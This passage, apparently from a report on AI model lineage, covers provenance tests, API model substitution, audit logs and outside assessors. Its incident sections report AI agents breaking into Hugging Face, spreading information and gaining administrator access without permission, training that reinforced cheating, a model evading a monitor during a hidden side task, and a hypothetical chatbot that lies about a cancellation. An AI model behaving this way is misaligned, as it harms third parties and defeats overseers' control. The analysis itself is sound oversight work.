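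*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) closed some of these gaps. Models perform unusually well for a while on examples they have just been trained on, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data supposedly used most recently. The developer must also commit to its random seed in advance. These checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning.

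Small additions of data are harder to detect. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned, and a developer could train on that many within one interval. A verifier who reruns a random 1% of the intervals has a 1% chance of including that one.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid both the tolerance and the sampling, but they are far too slow for now. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million weights. Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that GPT-4o has 20,000 times as many weights.

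### Working out a model's ancestry without a record

When a developer has no lineage record, or has one that nobody trusts, investigators can look for signs of ancestry in the model itself. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspected parent and child the same short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and count how often both models continue with the same token. They then compare the child with a set of unrelated control models. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that one came from the other.

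In an evaluation on more than 600 models, a test for whether one model was derived from another was right about 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged, and it found 80% to 90% of the pairs that were related. A flag is less reliable when derived models are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones. If 10 of the 100 models tested are derived, it will flag about 13, and four or five of those will be unrelated.

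A model can also have several ancestors. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* tests whether any model in a pool of candidates is suspiciously close to the model in question. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest until none is suspiciously close. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases, and its lists had 2.1 models on average.

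Both studies used models with at most four billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to frontier models. Heavy retraining can hide a model's real parent, and two unrelated models may agree because they learned from similar text. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test.

Investigators can check a model's origin more reliably if they have its weights. Two models that started from the same random weights keep traces of them even after extensive training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models in *Independence Tests for Language Models* and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Their tests still worked after fine-tuning on up to 550 billion tokens. A developer could disguise a copy by reordering its neurons, which doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the team also built a test that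 first matches neurons that respond alike across the two models.

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B rather than training it from scratch. They measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, and found that the pattern across layers was very similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.927. Reuters reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building the model by further training another manufacturer's model and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

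A correlation of 0.927 means little without knowing how high unrelated models of similar design score. Outsiders could not easily verify Huawei's denial either. Early checkpoints would have been much better evidence, because a model trained from scratch begins with random weights unrelated to Qwen's. If Huawei had filed hashes of those checkpoints with an outsider during training, it could also have shown that it had not made them up afterwards.

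### Testing what is behind an API

Someone who uses a model through an API usually sees only text, and has to infer from it whether the provider is running the advertised model. Customers of unofficial resellers have reason to doubt that it is. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from three such services in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and 11 failed an identity test. On a medical exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% and the resellers' versions about 37%. Researchers had used services of this kind in 187 academic papers. A failed test does not prove substitution, but some of those papers may well report results from a different model than the one they name.

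A compressed copy is much harder to detect than a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of original models from that of their compressed versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

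A provider may also replace the model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is a test for this case. The auditor runs the advertised model on their own computer and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature to cancel this overall shift. Answers that remain very surprising may have come from another model, and the auditor raises an alarm if there are too many of them.

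The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints where no model had been substituted. When another model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, which was the previous version of the same model. Customers would also get the previous version if a provider failed to update a server. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API fees, so an auditor can afford to repeat it before accusing anyone.

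*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. They can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), a monitor sampled a model's answers every hour while researchers made five kinds of change to it. The monitor detected all of them at the next check except a small change in temperature, which took 18 checks.

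Customers can't use such a monitor to check whether they had the approved model to begin with. An evaluator could make that check possible by recording the same kind of sample while testing the approved version and publishing it for comparison. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could tune a new version to give the expected answers, so the evaluator would need to keep some of the prompts secret.

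## How auditors and investigators use lineage

A monitor that samples a model's answers can alert customers to a change, but it can't show what the developer did or who approved it. Auditors and investigators with access to the company's records can find out, if the records are good enough. They may be looking into one harmful answer or checking a sample of past releases that nobody has complained about.

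### The steps of an investigation

Suppose Heron Chat, the product from the earlier example, tells a customer on May 3 that it has cancelled an insurance policy when it hasn't. The customer complains on May 12. An investigator who opens Heron Chat that day will be testing Chat 1.1, because the company replaced Chat 1, the model that gave the false answer, on May 5. The investigator therefore starts with the deployment entries to find out which checkpoint was in use on May 3, and with which system prompt, classifiers and tools.

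The investigator next loads Chat 1 with its May 3 settings and repeats the conversation many times, since a model's answers vary. If the false claim recurs, the investigator can test earlier checkpoints to find where it began. If the company saved 1,000 checkpoints between Base 1 and Chat 1, testing the middle one shows which half to search. Repeating this narrows the search to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints in about ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This method works only if the fault persists once it appears.

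If the fault appears early in reinforcement learning, one suspect is Scorer 1, the reward model, which may have given high marks to any answer that sounded helpful. The timing doesn't prove this. To test it, the team would have to retrain from the last clean checkpoint with a corrected scorer and see whether the fault disappears, preferably more than once, because the random seed can change the outcome.

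Meanwhile, the investigator lists the other versions that the scorer could have influenced. Chat 1.1 started from Chat 1's weights, and Mini 1 learned from Chat 1's answers. Code 1 can wait, because the company graded it by running the programs it wrote. The company could stop both public products from handling cancellations, test them, and retrain whichever fails. Going back to the previous release would not help, since that release is Chat 1.

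The investigator also needs to know who approved Chat 1 and what they had read. Haas approved it based on Report 2, which covered dangerous capabilities and refusals but not honesty about finished tasks. Disciplining Haas would not fix that gap for the next release, so the company should add the missing test. If Haas had seen that the model failed an honesty test and approved it anyway, the problem would be Haas's decision.

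### The reward-code error in Claude's training

In 2026, Anthropic had to trace a fault in its training. The company generally tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning its models write out, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to this reasoning. In some cases, that code included preference models, which score answers.

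The error affected about 8% of the episodes, or individual attempts at a task, in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, had the same fault in their training, but Anthropic gives no separate percentages for them.

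The passages that describe the error do not explain how Anthropic found it. A footnote to the first passage states that the company removed some content to protect its intellectual property. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether a routine check caught the error, which would suggest that the checks work, or someone found it by chance, which would suggest that there may be others.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the reasoning down. One test requires a model to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error is unlikely to fully explain this rise,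 because it also affected Opus 4.6, which was presumably among the models near zero. Anthropic could learn more by training two small models on the affected tasks, one with the error and one without, though a small model might not react as a large one does.

Correcting the reward code would not necessarily remove the effect from later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If it trains a successor on Mythos Preview's transcripts, habits that came from the reward-code error could spread the same way. An investigator would therefore have to trace the training data as well as the weights. Outsiders can't do this for Claude, because Anthropic's system cards don't name the models that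 supplied the synthetic data.

Anthropic published all this on the day it announced the model. It had also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and judged that none posed a significant safety risk at this level of capability. But it conceded that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### Which models broke into Hugging Face

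OpenAI's first public description of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was misleading. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which many readers would have taken to be the company's next product. A week later, OpenAI explained that this second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

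OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) calls the prototype Internal Model 1. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running this model did most of the damage, but some running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, also took part.

The difference was in the safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models in the test ran without the cyber classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that protect the commercial product. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its production software and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. An investigator who recorded only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have greatly overstated the danger to customers, or greatly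 understated what the weights could do without the safeguards.

### Why it mattered that Astra was not involved

OpenAI was about six weeks from releasing GPT-6 Astra when it disclosed the break-in. Astra had not taken part, so the reviewers had to judge how much they could infer about it from the behaviour of other models. If it had taken part, they would have had direct evidence of a severe failure in a model awaiting approval.

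On July 19, in a separate test run, agents using another unreleased model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, helped by material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra but was "a distinct model with different post-training".

How reassuring the distinction is depends on which training step caused the behaviour. Astra may not have shared the behaviour if it came from post-training, but could have if it came from pretraining or from data that both models learned from.

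OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security incident, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, which led investigators to the training records. A reinforcement learning run that contributed to Internal Model 1 had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common as training went on. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission also increased. These records suggest that post-training was at least part of the cause for Internal Model 1, but they don't show this for Astra's relative.

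Tests on Astra itself are better evidence. Its clean result in OpenAI's honeypot test counts in its favour, although it did not repeat that result in UK AISI's similar simulations.

### What OpenAI shut down and what it changed

OpenAI had to find every copy of the prototype and every related model. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used its model family, and the company had locked down the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 and the models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. The company had missed it for six days during an emergency that involved teams from across the business. With a lineage record linked to a list of running models, staff should have been able to find it in one search.

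The response also revealed that nobody with enough authority had understood the early warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have been. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Incident leaders who dealt with an outage on July 5 did not understand why the agents' communication mattered, and cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

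OpenAI is therefore defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause work or approve restarting it. It is setting severity thresholds for intervening during reinforcement learning. It is also extending alignment tests to models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation, so models that customers will never use will no longer be exempt.

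OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving the monitor during the investigation specifically to catch these kinds of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind.

### A log that reveals tampering

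Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the records since the incident. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026, which covers deployments and incidents as well as training and approvals, addresses this by linking its entries in a hash chain. For each new entry, the software computes

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁),

where H is a standard hash function and hashₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

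Suppose entry 41 is Dolan's waiver for the Heron patch, and someone deletes it to make the missing tests look like an oversight. Entry 42 still contains the waiver's hash, which does not match the entry now before it. A program that recomputes the hashes in order will report the mismatch.

A simple chain has two weaknesses. Someone who controls the whole file can delete the waiver and recompute every later hash, which leaves no mismatches. They can also remove the most recent entries, and the shorter chain will still be valid. An outsider can detect both changes if the company regularly sends them the latest hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services and digital signatures to strengthen the log.

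They built a small open-source version in Python. It has an add-on for training software, and it can also register datasets and record requests to a running model. It stores hashes of the requests and answers, so it doesn't need to keep people's full conversations. Staff enter approvals, waivers and signed statements through a separate tool, and a checker tests the chain.

Ojewale and colleagues ran the components to produce a short sample log, and described how a full audit trail would help in two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. This shows that the software is fairly easy to attach to common tools, but not that investigators would reach better conclusions with it or that busy staff would give honest reasons for their waivers. They call for studies of how developers and auditors use such logs.

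### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. They should not work for the teams they check, and in most large companies they report to the board. The safety team tests models, and an internal auditor would check whether it tested the right model and whether anyone released that model before the results were in.

With good lineage records, auditors can do much of this by sampling. An auditor could pick 25 past releases and check whether the approval, the test report and the file deployed to the servers all have the same hash. If 10% of releases had a mismatch, the sample would include at least one about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). The auditor could then look for a waiver that explains the mismatch. A check like this could find checkpoint B before any customer was harmed.

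Few AI companies describe anything like this, as the low scores from Stelling and colleagues showed. Anthropic gives the full text of its risk documents to an internal Stress-Testing Team and lets technical employees more broadly read it. It also asks reviewers whether the redactions in the public version are appropriate. Having so many people challenge a risk assessment is useful, but they are reviewing an argument, while an auditor would trace individual releases through the records.

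At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversee the investigation and repairs that followed the Hugging Face incident. The advisory group also recommends whether to release models, so it isn't independent of the decisions an auditor would check. The internal teams that the White House Accord requires by December 31 could provide an independent check if companies let them examine release decisions.

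### Outside investigators before November

Outsiders have usually had limited time and worked on the company's terms. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. But METR did get the final checkpoint, along with a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, so readers know which model the results describe.

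The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was closer to an audit. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was a joint project with METR. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

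That statement makes the report much more useful, because readers would otherwise have to guess what was missing. The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, so it missed the warnings in May and the July 19 episode with Astra's relative. Readers must rely largely on OpenAI's account of how that model differed from Astra. OpenAI also decides whether the investigators get access again, which gives them some reason to soften their criticism.

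### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A longer arrangement began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to place assessors inside the company. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols cover the scope of the work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The rules on talking to employees are especially welcome after the dismissals in October.

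Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. To answer the first question, Apollo will need to know which tasks and graders were used to train each checkpoint. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture deception and reward hacking.

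| Outside review | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | Not comparable, as METR tested remotely | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and unedited reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Redwood Research and METR, August 2026 | Three people, six days in total | On site, for one incident | OpenAI made redactions, and the report states whether they mattered |
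| Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce, from November 2026 | Six weeks | On site, for OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

The extra time is a large improvement. Three people can do at most 18 days' work in six days, while six people working full-time for four months can do about 500.

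Access is more contentious. Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for running the pilot at all and for its choice of partners, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

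An agreed scope especially limits assessors when they investigate lineage. If Apollo finds a worrying behavior in one model, the cause may be a grader that another team built or a dataset that an older model generated. An employee could simply ask the other team, but an assessor may first have to negotiate permission to see the records, and OpenAI would then learn what the assessor suspected before granting access.

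*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. A long delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a model in public use deceives people, since users could protect themselves if they knew. A fixed deadline would let OpenAI delay publication but not prevent it.

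OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This doesn't give Apollo access to anything, but if Apollo explains that it could not examine the relevant training run, readers can give less weight to a clean result.

### What a company can reasonably withhold

Companies give different reasons for keeping lineage records from outsiders. Anthropic redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Both reasons can justify leaving a detail out of a public report, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding it from an assessor who works on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

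Ojewale and colleagues also suggest committing to an entry without revealing it when several organisations need the record. A company would publish a signed reference to the private entry, along with the model's version and file hashes. It could not then secretly replace the entry once an investigation began.

Companies sometimes need to limit what they share for security reasons, because a complete lineage record shows where the weights are stored and which safeguards each copy lacks, which could help a thief choose a target. Assessors seldom need the storage details, so a company can leave those out and still show the model's history.

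Legal exposure is the most awkward consideration because companies have less reason to admit to it. OpenAI engaged some of its outside experts on the incident, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. In the United States, that arrangement can help keep the experts' work confidential in later lawsuits. Confidentiality may encourage people to speak frankly during an investigation, but it also gives the company more control over which findings become public. In this case, OpenAI published a long technical report along with the outsiders' reports.

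If every waiver could become evidence in court, some managers will stop writing down their reasons for granting them. A gate that blocks a model's release without a signed reason makes this harder. A manager who approved a risky release for a sensible, recorded reason is also in a better position than one who recorded nothing. The risk of lawsuits is therefore a poor reason to keep sparse records, although it may justify limiting who reads them.

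### How long to keep records and old weights

The EU requires developers to keep model documentation for ten years from the day a model goes on the market. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither rule sets how long a company must keep a model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

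Investigators need a model's weights as well as its records, because the records cover only the questions someone thought to ask at the time. If a new kind of deception is discovered in 2028, investigators can find out whether Chat 1 had it only by running the model. They also need the system prompt, the classifiers and software that can still load the weights.

Storage is cheap compared with training. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, that costs $480 a year, or $480,000 for a thousand checkpoints. Security is a bigger concern than the expense, since every stored copy could be stolen, and an old model may have weaker safeguards than its replacement.

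OpenAI's treatment of Internal Model 1 is a reasonable pattern for handling dangerous weights. It deactivated the model, moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and encrypted the prototype. Deleting everything would have protected better against theft, but would have made it impossible to test a new explanation of the incident. To run such tests, investigators must be able to get temporary access to the weights, and the company should log each use.

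A sensible minimum would be to keep every approved version, and the checkpoints it came from, for as long as any descendant is in use and for ten years afterwards. The EU's rule for documents also lasts ten years, but this period would start later because a fault can pass to a successor long after the original model has gone. For abandoned candidates, a company could keep the test results and hashes and delete most of the weights after a year or so, unless the candidate was involved in an incident or supplied data to another model.

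Customers' conversations need a shorter retention limit because they contain private information. A company can delete the text and keep its hash. A customer who has saved an exact copy of the conversation could then prove that it took place, and the deployment record would identify the model that answered.
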